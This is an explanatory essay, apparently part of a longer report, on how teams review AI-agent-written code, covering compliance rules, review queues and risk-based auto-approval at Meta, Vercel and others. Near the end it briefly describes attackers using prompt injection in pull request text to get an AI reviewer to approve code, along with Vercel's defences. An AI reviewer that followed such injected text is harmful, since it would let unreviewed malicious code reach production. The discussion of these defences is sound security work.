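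However, PCI DSS also accepts automated code review, and its conditions on reviewers apply only to manual review. A company that uses automated review still needs documented approval from an authorised party before changing a live system, but that person doesn't have to read the code. The standard also doesn't define whether an engineer who directed an agent is the "author" of what it wrote. An engineer who wanted to satisfy the rule's purpose would assume she is.

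Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and auditors of the larger ones examine those controls as well. The Act doesn't mention code review. The idea of a second person comes from the frameworks that companies use to meet this duty. Under the most common one, from the accounting and auditing coalition COSO, management should separate incompatible duties, or find alternative controls where separation isn't practical. Sales tax feeds into the accounts, so an auditor might pick some changes to the shop's tax code and ask for evidence that the developer didn't approve and release them alone. A logged approval usually provides that evidence, but it is much harder for an auditor to establish whether the approver read the change.

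OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, can't require anything, but many companies adopt its recommendations. Its list of the top ten risks in build and release systems ranks insufficient flow control first. This weakness lets an attacker with access to one system push malicious code into production without anyone else's approval. OWASP recommends protected branches, no exempt accounts and limits on automatic merging. Its general Top 10 for 2025 is more explicit about people. It counts a process as weak if one person can write code and take it to production without oversight from another human being, so an AI's approval isn't enough, however good the AI is.

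### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, which Amazon denies. The report followed several failures of Amazon's online shop, one of which left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported that outage to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed it on "a software code deployment".

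Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, summarises the newspaper's account for *Fortune*. Internal documents described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes as one of the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the shop's technology, reportedly told staff that a weekly operations meeting would discuss new safeguards, including the sign-off. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

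Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the meeting was routine. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread a proposal. Public information doesn't show which happened, so Amazon is a poor example of a company that adopted senior sign-off.

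Even if Amazon's version is right, the incident gives some support to the second position. A rule about AI-written code would not have covered an engineer who acted on bad advice, but requiring a second person for any change to an important system might have caught the mistake. Amazon announced a roughly similar rule after a separate disruption in December 2025 at its cloud business, AWS. According to The Stack, Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" without explaining who counts as a peer.

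At least one other company seems to have adopted senior sign-off. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, mentions an engineer whose employer began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after outages. The engineer was one of 21 people whom the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton interviewed.

Such a rule takes up the time of the people who have the least of it. Suppose two engineers in the hypothetical team of eight are senior and all the code is AI-generated. The other six open 60 PRs a week of 300 lines each, a total of 18,000 lines that would take 60 hours to read. Each senior engineer would spend 30 hours a week reading them.

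### What AI companies say about their own code

Anthropic's public position changed substantially during 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced its review tool in March, said the tool would not approve PRs because "that's still a human call". By August, Clinton described code that Claude both reviews and merges. He writes that human accountability remains central, but here that means Anthropic logs every automated approval and people later check a sample weighted towards risky changes. Some codebases keep strict human approval. In October, Osmani, Lunt and Wang wrote that the Claude Code team aims to merge most PRs with at most one human involved, who can be the author. That team has therefore given up the second position for most changes. An undated Anthropic training course nevertheless tells customers to set up branch protection that requires a code owner's approval.

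Google's most recent account, *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, April 2026), describes how one team of engineers in the Office of the CTO works alongside agents. People there still approve changes, but a reviewer in another time zone may give a conditional approval that takes effect if the tests pass, which avoids a twelve-hour wait. If the tests fail and the author changes the code to fix them, however, then unless the software dismisses the approval, it covers code the reviewer never saw.

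OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that people could, but didn't have to, review pull requests for one product its agents had built. None of these statements is a company-wide rule.

### Approving without reading

A required approval takes one click, and branch protection doesn't check whether the reviewer has read the change. Boonstra saw developers on the team begin to click "Approve" reflexively when faced with a constant stream of small requests, such as improving one line or adjusting an agent's use of a tool. Approving a whole PR is a bigger decision, but a reviewer with ten PRs waiting is under similar pressure.

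If nobody reads the code, most of the reasons for requiring a second person no longer apply. The approver won't notice that the tax rule is wrong. An intruder with a stolen account can't push malicious code directly, but can open a pull request and wait for someone to approve it unread. The record still contains two names, which may make things worse if the author and the approver are each less careful because they rely on the other to check.

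Defenders of the rule can reply that it should require evidence that the reviewer read the change. A team could reject approvals without comments and ask reviewers to write what they checked and what the change might break. For the tax fix, a reviewer might report that she refunded a test order and got the right amount back. GitHub can also block a merge until someone has marked every review comment as resolved, though this has no effect if the reviewer made no comments.

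Written evidence of review is easy to fake, for the same reason that an author's explanations are. On Boonstra's team, every PR comes with an AI-generated summary of the change, what it might break and how risky it is. The summary should help a careful reviewer decide where to look, but it also gives a careless one a plausible comment to paste. Review speed isn't reliable evidence either. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls both when reviewers get better tools and when they stop reading, and a dashboard can't show which of these happened.

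Checks that reviewers can't prepare for are more convincing. Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, and a company could test people the same way if it kept the planted bugs from reaching customers. A manager could also pick a few approved PRs each week and ask the approvers to explain them in person. Colleagues may resent both checks as traps. If the checks work, reviewers will read what they approve, which takes hours that a team with a growing queue doesn't have. The team then has to merge fewer changes or exempt some from the rule.

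## The third position: produce code no faster than people can review it

Supporters of the third position would rather merge fewer changes than exempt some from review. They also want authors to read their code and colleagues to approve it. But they expect people to stop doing both as the review queue grows, so they start by limiting how much code the agents write.

### Zechner's and Woodruff's proposals

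*Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026) argued for this position in March. Zechner created Pi, the software framework behind the AI agent OpenClaw, and Willison (2026) thinks this gives his criticism of agents considerable credibility.

Zechner's main concern is how fast small mistakes accumulate. People and agents both write duplicate functions and needless abstractions, each harmless alone. But a person can only write so much code in a day and has a reason to clean up the mess, because they have to work in it. Agents lack both of these restraints. If both made one such mistake per hundred lines, a person writing 200 lines a day would add two, while agents writing 20,000 would add 200.

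He also thinks the damage compounds. Before an agent changes anything, it has to find the code it should alter or reuse, and it misses more of that code as the codebase grows. It then writes duplicates, which make the codebase larger still. The team may notice only when it can't add a feature or a release deletes users' data. By then the team can't trust its tests, because agents wrote those too.

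Zechner proposes limiting the code generated each day to what the engineer can review. He would also write the architecture and the interfaces between parts of the system by hand, because writing slowly helps people work out what they want. He would still let agents do jobs that need no knowledge of the whole system or that nobody's revenue depends on, provided a person makes the final check. Zechner admits that his evidence is anecdotal. It consists mostly of outages, buggy products and what he hears from other developers.

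Suppose each engineer in the hypothetical team of eight can spend two hours a day reading code, at 300 lines an hour. The author and a colleague both have to read every line, so each engineer spends one hour on the code they generated and one on a colleague's. His limit therefore allows each engineer to generate 300 lines a day, which an agent can write in minutes.

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reached a similar view in November. If eight people have fixed hours for review and each produces three times as much code, review either takes up most of their time or becomes a formality. In a follow-up essay, Woodruff proposed the "Half Rule", under which engineers generate half as much code, cap the size of each change and review their own code first. The rule restricts what enters the review queue, because engineers control how much code they submit and its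 condition. Woodruff doubts that hiring would help much, because most reviewers work on code they already know, and new employees would not know it yet.

Generating half as much code is a rule of thumb, and it may still leave too much to review. Agents raised the hypothetical team's weekly output from 6,000 lines to 24,000. Half of that is 12,000 lines, or five hours of reading per engineer, which is twice the original load. To match the original load, the team would have to generate a quarter as much. Zechner's version, which bases output on the time available for reading, should suit more teams than a fixed fraction.

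### How a review queue behaves

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it. Over the long run, if the queue is stable,

items waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time.

Suppose a team has 40 open PRs, and each day 10 new ones arrive and 10 merge. A PR therefore waits an average of 40 ÷ 10 = 4 days to merge.

Now suppose that 15 PRs arrive each day and the team still merges 10. The queue grows by five a day, so the wait keeps rising and the law no longer gives a stable average. After 20 working days, 140 PRs are open and the expected wait for a new one is 14 days. The imbalance could be much larger. Danjou writes in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that a developer who could write perhaps two PRs a day can produce five or six with AI, while a reviewer can handle only as many as before.

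Real queues don't grow forever, because authors abandon PRs or reviewers start approving them unread. In the second case, the queue looks healthy again. A stable queue therefore doesn't prove that a team produces code no faster than people can review it.

The law also shows why a cap on open PRs may slow a team less than it seems to. If the team can review only 10 PRs a day, it merges 10 a day whether 40 are waiting or 20. With 20 waiting, each takes two days instead of four. The shorter wait also helps because the code around an old PR changes and its author forgets the details. The blogger apenwarr estimates that a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours to get through a colleague's review, almost all of it waiting. The estimate is based on a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. Apenwarr knows of no theoretical basis for the rule.

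Producing code exactly as fast as people can review it would still be too fast, because PRs arrive in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. Reviewers who are idle on Monday can't use that time for Tuesday's rush. The table shows the simplest standard model of a queue with random arrivals and review times, for one reviewer who can handle an average of 10 PRs a day.

| PRs arriving per day | Average number open | Average time to finish |
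| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | Half a day |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days |
| 10 | No stable average | No stable average |

A real team is more complicated, but it faces the same trade-off. Using the last bit of review capacity makes everyone wait much longer, so a sensible limit leaves reviewers some slack.

### Limits on size, open PRs and agents

Agents have made changes larger as well as more numerous. Houck reports that the software analytics company DX found the median PR grew by 64%. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they now encounter oversized PRs more often, and 13% less often. Woodruff proposes a cap on size and Houck recommends small changes, but neither gives an example of a company that enforces a maximum.

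A cap on PR size doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. An agent can split a 900-line change into three 300-line PRs, and the reviewer then has to work out how they fit together. Authors can get around a cap on the number of open PRs by making each one larger, so a team that wants to limit its reading needs both caps.

Open-source projects have gone furthest in capping open PRs. In February, GitHub (2026) added a setting that lets only collaborators open PRs in a repository. In June, GitHub (2026) added a less drastic option that lets maintainers limit how many PRs a person without write access may have open at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count towards the limit. PRs that an agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

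Several projects have set their own limits. WooCommerce, which makes online shop software, sets a fixed limit for outside contributors. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large systems, adopted a sliding scale that Shkuro (2026) proposed in January in *Introduce PR limits for new contributors*. Choinière (2026) reports in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that the mapping software project GRASS GIS deliberately set a high limit. Godot (2026), a game engine project, restricts the kind of work rather than the amount. The note-taking app Joplin announced the most severe limit in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*.

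| Project | Limit on outsiders or newcomers |
| --- | --- |
| WooCommerce | 3 open PRs, later including drafts after some people opened too many |
| Jaeger | 1 open PR for a first-time contributor, 2 after one merged PR, 3 after two, then no limit |
| GRASS GIS | 20 open PRs |
| Godot | No new features or major restructuring without permission until a contributor has more than 3 merged PRs |
| Joplin | No PRs from people the maintainers don't already know |

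The GRASS GIS limit mainly protects against a flood of PRs from one account. Linda Karlovská, a participant in the project's discussion, suggested that a limit of two or three might also make contributors think harder about what belongs in the software. GitHub likewise argues that a person who can open only a few PRs has to choose the best ones before a maintainer sees any. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project told GitHub that the limit had made the team want to review PRs again. That is encouraging, but GitHub picked the testimonial to promote its own feature and published no figures on PR quality.

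A limit per person also doesn't limit the total number of PRs waiting for review. If 200 strangers each open three, the maintainers have 600 to review. GitHub admits that its cap doesn't stop people from spreading PRs over hundreds of repositories.

The caps work better in a small team with fixed membership. If the eight engineers may each have two open PRs, the queue can't exceed 16, and a team that merges eight a day will clear it in two days. An engineer at the limit has to merge or close one before opening another, and can review colleagues' PRs while waiting. However, GitHub's setting doesn't apply to people with write access, which employees normally have, so a company would have to enforce the limit with its own tools or by agreement.

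Of these examples, Joplin's pause comes closest to stopping new work when the queue is long. Its maintainers explain that contributions used to save them time because writing a feature took longer than reviewing it. With AI, they say, reviewing takes longer, so they might as well ask Claude for the feature themselves. They dislike the pause, which they consider contrary to the spirit of open source, and they acknowledge that it also excludes skilled contributors they don't know. Godot has tried harder to keep a path open for newcomers, who can still fix bugs and write documentation. Its maintainers find it demoralising to write feedback that goes to a machine when they had hoped to train a future reviewer.

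The examples of other limits are mostly personal habits or proposals. In *Slowing Down in the Age of Coding Agents*, larve describes usually running one or two agent tasks at a time, because working out the shape of the product already takes most of one person's attention. Meta caps the number of automated changes its systems make in a day, but this limits the systems more than the engineers who direct them. Houck recommends protected time for reviewers but doesn't name a company that sets aside a fixed number of hours. Newman and colleagues report that developers rated support and resources for review among the most helpful things an organisation can provide. This support includes time, but also writing down unwritten knowledge for AI tools to use.

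### How much work people take on, and how much review they want

An individual limit requires people to stop when they could easily start another task. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, found people doing the opposite in research that *Harvard Business Review* featured in 2026. Ye told Berkeley's Laura Counts that they had studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye regularly watched people work and attended their meetings, and the study included more than 40 interviews across departments.

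Employees used AI to take on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that they would not have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, so breaks disappeared. They also worked on several tasks at once, and some ran multiple agents while reviewing code or sitting in meetings. They did much of this without being asked. At the time they described momentum and greater ability, but looking back they sometimes described being busier and less able to disconnect.

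The study followed one company, had no comparison group and didn't measure the quality of anyone's code. Ye's warning that constant switching can harm judgement and cause errors is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The more useful finding for the third position is that people voluntarily increased their workloads. If so, a team probably can't rely on each engineer to stop at a sensible point. Ye recommends pausing before major decisions, grouping non-urgent updates and protecting time to concentrate, but doesn't want to slow innovation.

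Time saved writing code also doesn't automatically become time for review. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Thorough reviewers may suffer most. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineering leaders, that he has heard of some reviewers now approving any code in which AI review finds no serious problems, while colleagues who still read carefully feel overloaded.

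Developers don't necessarily want less review, though. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week and what share of their time they would ideally give each. They invited 6,000 people in June and July 2024, and 484 completed the survey. Review took about 5% of the week, while Houck, a co-author, cites an ideal share of about 7%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers saw review as a way to avoid some later debugging.

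Developers tended to be less satisfied with their week the more their share of time spent on review exceeded their ideal. This is weak evidence of harm, because the study tested the same relationship for 16 activities and one result of this strength could easily arise by chance. The study also found no clear relationship between excess review and self-rated productivity.

The survey also predates the spread of capable coding agents. In 2026, Newman and colleagues found six to ten hours of review a week, but the two surveys aren't directly comparable because the later one went to people who had recently commented in a repository, who probably review more than average. Six hours is still twice what the earlier group wanted, and most respondents in the later survey found review more draining than before.

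### Targets that reward production

A limit on output is hard to keep when managers reward output. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that performance reviews might count a target such as merging three PRs a week. Another complained that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and leave review time out of the plan. Colleagues add to the pressure. A third interviewee said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review." In the survey, 42% of respondents felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% felt it less often.

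Woodruff blames companies' focus on what is easy to count, such as features shipped, tickets closed and the percentage of engineers using AI. Engineers don't get bonuses for sending back PRs they can't explain. One company ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Woodruff also expects boards to start asking why review is so slow, because in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 341% by 2031 if review speeds up as fast as coding, but only 58% if it doesn't.

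These incentives can make a cap encourage people to approve code they haven't read. Suppose the hypothetical team allows two open PRs per person but judges engineers by how many they merge. An engineer who has reached the limit needs a colleague's approval before starting the next change, and the colleague needs the engineer's approval too. The quickest way for both to meet their targets is to approve each other's work unread. The queue would stay short, and a manager looking only at the number of open PRs would think the cap had worked.

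The target therefore has to change along with the limit. A manager could give engineers credit for finding a serious problem or deciding against a feature. Zechner considers saying no to features part of the job, but dashboards don't track the features a team rightly rejects.

### What a team gives up

A team that writes only as much code as it can review will go without some useful code. A competitor that doesn't limit its agents may launch gift subscriptions in March while the careful team is still reviewing its own in June, and customers won't know which code somebody read. In *Cognitive Debt*, the host of the podcast ADI Pod accepts Zechner's limit for individual projects but thinks it "doesn't scale to teams with ten agents per person". If each agent writes 300 lines a day, one engineer has 3,000 lines to read each day, which takes ten hours at 300 lines an hour. Under Zechner's rule,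 most of the agents would have to stop writing code for release.

The podcast's co-host, Rahul Yadav, makes an economic case for going faster. He argues that code is now so cheap that a company should ship quickly, find out what customers want, and have better, cheaper models clean up the code later. In his view, a product's value depends more on whether people want it than on how tidy it is. Another participant, Dan Lasky, would make an exception for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as moving a database.

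Defenders of pacing can accept much of this. Zechner suggests using agents to try ideas nobody would otherwise have time for, then keeping only the good ones. Ten agents could produce ten versions of a checkout page, and the engineer could test them as a customer would and submit one for review. The podcast's host also sees a problem with Yadav's loan, which is that a future model may repair bad code but can't give the team the understanding they never built.

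They can also question how large the lost gains are. Osmani cites data from the analytics company GitClear, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users through 2025, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. These figures use different baselines, so they don't support Osmani's conclusion that AI yields four times the code for roughly a tenth more value. Daily users may already have written more code than non-users before they had AI, and many may have been using it a year earlier. The data also predate the much stronger agents of 2026. They still show that the volume of code is a poor measure of what a company would lose by slowing down.

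The queue arithmetic is a better reply, but it works only against some rivals. If a rival also reads every change and its reviewers are just as fast, its extra PRs wait for review and the paced team ships as much. A rival that has stopped reading some of its code can ship more. The paced team then has to hope that unread changes will eventually hurt the rival more than being early helped it. That is a reasonable bet for code that charges customers' cards, but a poor one for an internal dashboard that anyone can fix the next morning, and Zechner doesn't ask for the same care there.

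## The fourth position: reserve human review for risky changes

The fourth position bases a rule on that difference. A team sorts changes by the harm they could do, has people review the dangerous ones, and lets software review and merge the rest. Supporters accept that some of the code will go unread, but argue that nobody was really reading much of it before.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes what the web-hosting company Vercel found in a codebase that gets more than 400 PRs a week. PRs took an average of 29 hours to merge. Reviewers approved over half of them without comment and approved 18% in under five minutes.

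North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, thinks the problem is how teams allocate attention. At Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, about 40 PRs a day waited for the same senior engineers. A typo fix doesn't need a senior engineer, while a change to the code that keeps customers' data apart may need two. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) adds that requiring a person to read every line limits agents' output to what people can read. Supporters of the third position want that limit, but supporters of the fourth consider it wasteful.

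A short change can be riskier than a long one. North gives the example of a twelve-line database change that locks a table of fifty million rows and takes the product down, and contrasts it with a harmless 3,000-line change that regenerates code from an updated specification. A team that decides what to review by length would look hardest at the harmless one. Teams therefore need some other way to estimate risk before anyone has read the change.

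### How Meta scores risk

Meta built its risk score to manage code freezes rather than human review. It used to freeze parts of its codebase during busy periods such as Black Friday, so that nobody could merge a change that might break something. For a time, experts chose which folders to freeze, and a freeze blocked even edits to comments in those folders. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident.

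The first version was a simple statistical model with about a dozen inputs, such as the number of files in the change, whether the same file had caused an earlier incident, and how many changes the author had merged before. It couldn't take code as input. The later version is a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident. Its inputs are the change's title, the author's test plan and the code, and the score is the probability it estimates for the "incident" label.

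Abreu and colleagues tested both versions on about 181,000 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. They asked how many of those 305 changes Meta would have stopped by blocking the riskiest changes.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
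| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The last row matters most for the fourth position. The riskier half of changes caused 88.5% of the incidents, so the safer half caused the other 11.5%, or about 35. That is one incident per 2,600 changes, compared with one per 335 in the riskier half. The score separates changes well, but even the half it rates safer causes some incidents.

Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on the live system. Colleagues had still reviewed those changes, so a wrong score only meant that a reviewed change was merged at a bad time. Using the score to skip review is riskier, because a wrong score then lets through code that no second person has read.

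### What RADAR does with a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why Meta took that step. In one year, significant lines per change rose 105.9% and changes per developer rose 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer merged about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

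Meta uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to review and merge some changes automatically, leaving the rest to people. RADAR first sorts each change by who or what submitted it, because that determines which checks apply.

| Who or what submitted the change | Highest risk percentile allowed | AI review of each change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed script that makes the same edit everywhere | No limit | No |
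| An agent running a preset task on the trusted list | 50th | Yes |
| Other AI bots and preset tasks | 20th | Yes |
| An engineer | 5th by default | Yes |

A percentile of 20 means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify. These are common settings, but each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One organisation has effectively turned the score off for bots and relies on the AI review.

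Fixed scripts face the lightest requirements because people have already approved them and they can't deviate from what was approved. Preset agent tasks, which Meta calls runbooks, must first build a good record. A runbook is a stored prompt for one kind of job, such as removing dead code (code that nothing uses any more). To qualify, it needs 60 days without a production incident, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and enough merged changes to make that record reliable. Meta caps how many changes each runbook may merge per day, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with the best records. It also keeps a list of banned runbooks and excludes any with words such as "test" in the name, so that no agent can alter the testing system unobserved.

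The 60-day record can reveal problems that the score can't. A runbook that merged 2,000 changes a day would cause about five incidents a week at the 2023 rate for the safer half (one incident per 2,600 changes), so it would lose its place almost at once.

A change from an eligible source then goes through a series of checks, and a person reviews it if it fails any of them. The first checks are fixed rules that exclude open-source code, anything that needs additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley controls on financial reporting. If the online shop used RADAR, these rules would probably send its sales tax fix to a person, however low its risk score.

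The risk score and the AI review come next. A language model reads the change and checks whether every part fits a safe category, such as formatting, added logging, new tests or dead-code removal. Its confidence rating must be at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or high complexity disqualifies the change. Adams and colleagues don't report how often a change rated 8 turns out to be wrong, so the number is best read as a cut-off, not as an 80% probability.

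After some final automated validation, RADAR waits before letting an approved bot change merge. Each team can set the length of the wait, and anyone may reject the change during that time.

Suppose an agent deletes an old coupon function that nobody calls, and the change scores at the 35th percentile. If the agent was running a trusted runbook, the limit is 50, so the change goes to AI review and could merge without a person reading it. If the runbook isn't on the trusted list, the limit is 20, so a person has to review the change. If an engineer deletes the same function by hand, the default limit is 5, so a person has to review that change too.

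It can make sense to treat identical edits so differently, because a runbook that has made the same kind of deletion hundreds of times has a track record, while an engineer's change is usually a one-off. The strict limit for engineers is also useful because it applies to agent-written code that they submit under their own names, though Meta may not have intended this benefit. RADAR classifies a change by who submitted it, so this code counts as the engineer's whether or not she has read it.

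### Reviewing later and not reviewing

Changes from engineers can pass at two levels. At the first, the author may merge immediately and a colleague reviews the change afterwards. At the second, which has stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can always wait for a person to review the change before merging instead.

Deferring a review is a much smaller concession than waiving it. A deferred review can't prevent an incident, because the code is already live, but a colleague still reads the code, learns what changed and may fix a problem before the next release builds on it. If Meta waives the review, none of this happens. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a reviewer has less reason to hurry once the code is merged and no colleague is waiting. Adams and colleagues don't say how many deferred reviews people complete, or how carefully.

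The waiting period for bot changes is weaker than either kind of review. It gives people a chance to object, but if everybody is busy, the change merges as it would have without the wait.

With the conditional approval that Boonstra describes at Google Cloud, a person still reads the change before it merges, rather than afterwards as in a deferred review. This reduces waiting but leaves reviewers with just as much to read, so it does little for a team whose reviewers are short of hours. Boonstra's team saved effort by no longer arguing about style in disposable agent-written code and concentrating on the architecture.

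### What Meta's results show

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

The figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR accepts changes that look unlikely to cause incidents and leaves the dangerous ones to people. In the 2023 data, people had reviewed all the changes, yet the safer half had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half. RADAR's other filters, which favour changes like formatting and dead-code removal, should widen that gap considerably. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

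The ratios may also somewhat overstate RADAR's results, because they appear to count incidents and reverts per change reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the incidents and reverts came from that 62%, the merged changes had about a thirty-first of the usual incident rate and just over half the usual revert rate, which would still be good results.

A footnote in the paper may contain better evidence, because it addresses what a human reviewer would have added. Experts examined every incident by hand. The footnote's wording is awkward, but they seem to have judged that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, the experts were Meta's own staff judging in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

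Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the 25th percentile to the 50th, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not decline. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after Meta raised the limit, but only a single set of safety ratios for the whole period, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the newly allowed changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, did worse than the rest.

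The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which cannot be right because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck takes it to mean 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the cut is about 77%. Either is plausible because RADAR removes the wait for a colleague.

### A fairer comparison

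To learn what review adds, a company has to compare reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar risk. Vercel came close to doing this when it had a language model label each PR as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure and data integrity counted as high risk, and changes to styling, documentation and tests counted as low. An agent then approved the low-risk PRs, but authors could still ask a colleague for a review.

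Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk PRs that skipped human review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. The revert rate across all PRs had been 1.7%. So low-risk PRs had less than a quarter of the usual revert rate even when people reviewed them. This is the same selection effect that makes RADAR look better than it is.

It is harder to say whether review made any difference to the low-risk PRs. If the unreviewed ones had the same underlying revert rate of 0.39%, Vercel would have expected two or three reverts, so zero could easily be luck. Authors also chose which PRs to have reviewed, and probably picked the ones they were less sure of. Vercel puts the upper limit for the unreviewed group at 0.6%, which rules out a high revert rate but not a small loss of quality. Vercel also sells AI agents, including the one in the experiment.

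Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a larger difference, but from a weaker comparison. The customer-service software company merges over 19% of its PRs without a human reviewer. It reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-authored backend code and 5.39% for human-authored code. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code rather than who reviewed it. Agents are also involved in over 93% of Intercom's PRs, so the few that people still write by hand may well be the hardest.

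### What happens to the attention saved

The fourth position is meant to shorten the review queue, and people are supposed to spend the time they save on the risky changes. If 58% of PRs in the hypothetical team of eight skipped review, as at Vercel, and those PRs were as long as the rest, each engineer's weekly reading would fall from ten hours to 4.2. The real saving would be smaller, because a reviewer gets through a styling change faster than a payments change of the same length.

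Vercel saw some of the promised benefit. Its reviewers went from reviewing 13 PRs a week to about five. Large high-risk PRs got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But people waved through about 12% of high-risk PRs, almost the same share as before. The only rollback linked to an incident followed a change that the model had correctly labelled high-risk and a person had then approved.

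As a side effect, the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between six and ten in the evening, and weekend merges increased. Vercel presents this as freedom from other people's schedules, but Meta tightens its risk limit at weekends because fewer engineers are around to repair any damage.

The messaging company Customer.io reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that PRs its system sent to people took about a day to approve. The median before the system existed was 3.5 hours, but that included all the easy PRs, so risky changes may not have become slower to approve.

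The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised experiment at the other end of Meta's risk scale. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied the riskiest 5% of changes over five weeks, 15,794 in all. Half went through normal review. For the other half, Meta named an additional expert reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended expert. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

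The extra reviewer led to 6% more comments and 13% more abandoned changes. The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. The median time from start to finish rose by only 0.45%. This is good evidence that directing reviewers to risky changes alters what authors do, but the experiment didn't report whether it reduced incidents. An author can also get below the threshold by rewording a test plan or splitting the change, which may not make the code any safer.

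### Keeping risky changes out of the fast lane

Once low-risk changes can skip human review, authors have a reason to make their changes look low-risk. Intercom's agent refuses large PRs, and Intercom welcomes the pressure to keep changes small. But an author can also get under the size limit by splitting one risky change into five that look harmless. North's system avoids this incentive to split changes by ignoring size below about 10,000 lines and grading a PR on the problems that a dozen or more specialised AI reviewers find.

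An attacker has a stronger motive, and could try prompt injection through the text of a PR. Vercel strips invisible characters, gives its model no tools, and never lets it approve PRs from untrusted contributors. Phamous and colleagues concede that no defence is complete, but argue that the worst outcome is one wrongly approved PR. That is true of a single attack, though one PR can do a lot of harm.

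Honest mistakes are more common. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, so 8% would go through as low-risk if nothing else stopped them. Vercel therefore also has fixed rules that send changes to certain folders, and any PR with 100 or more files, to a person. Rewind's equivalent is a list of protected paths for each codebase, covering areas such as passwords, encryption and the approval rules themselves. An AI drafted the lists and people corrected them. Ordinary code applies them, so an AI reviewer cannot override them.

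*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends a separate check on routing decisions to find risky changes that were routed incorrectly. Rewind reads a sample of its AI reviewer's comments every quarter. It also reports that when people also reviewed PRs the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. That figure may overstate the AI's reliability, because a colleague who can see that the AI has approved a PR may not look hard for reasons to disagree.

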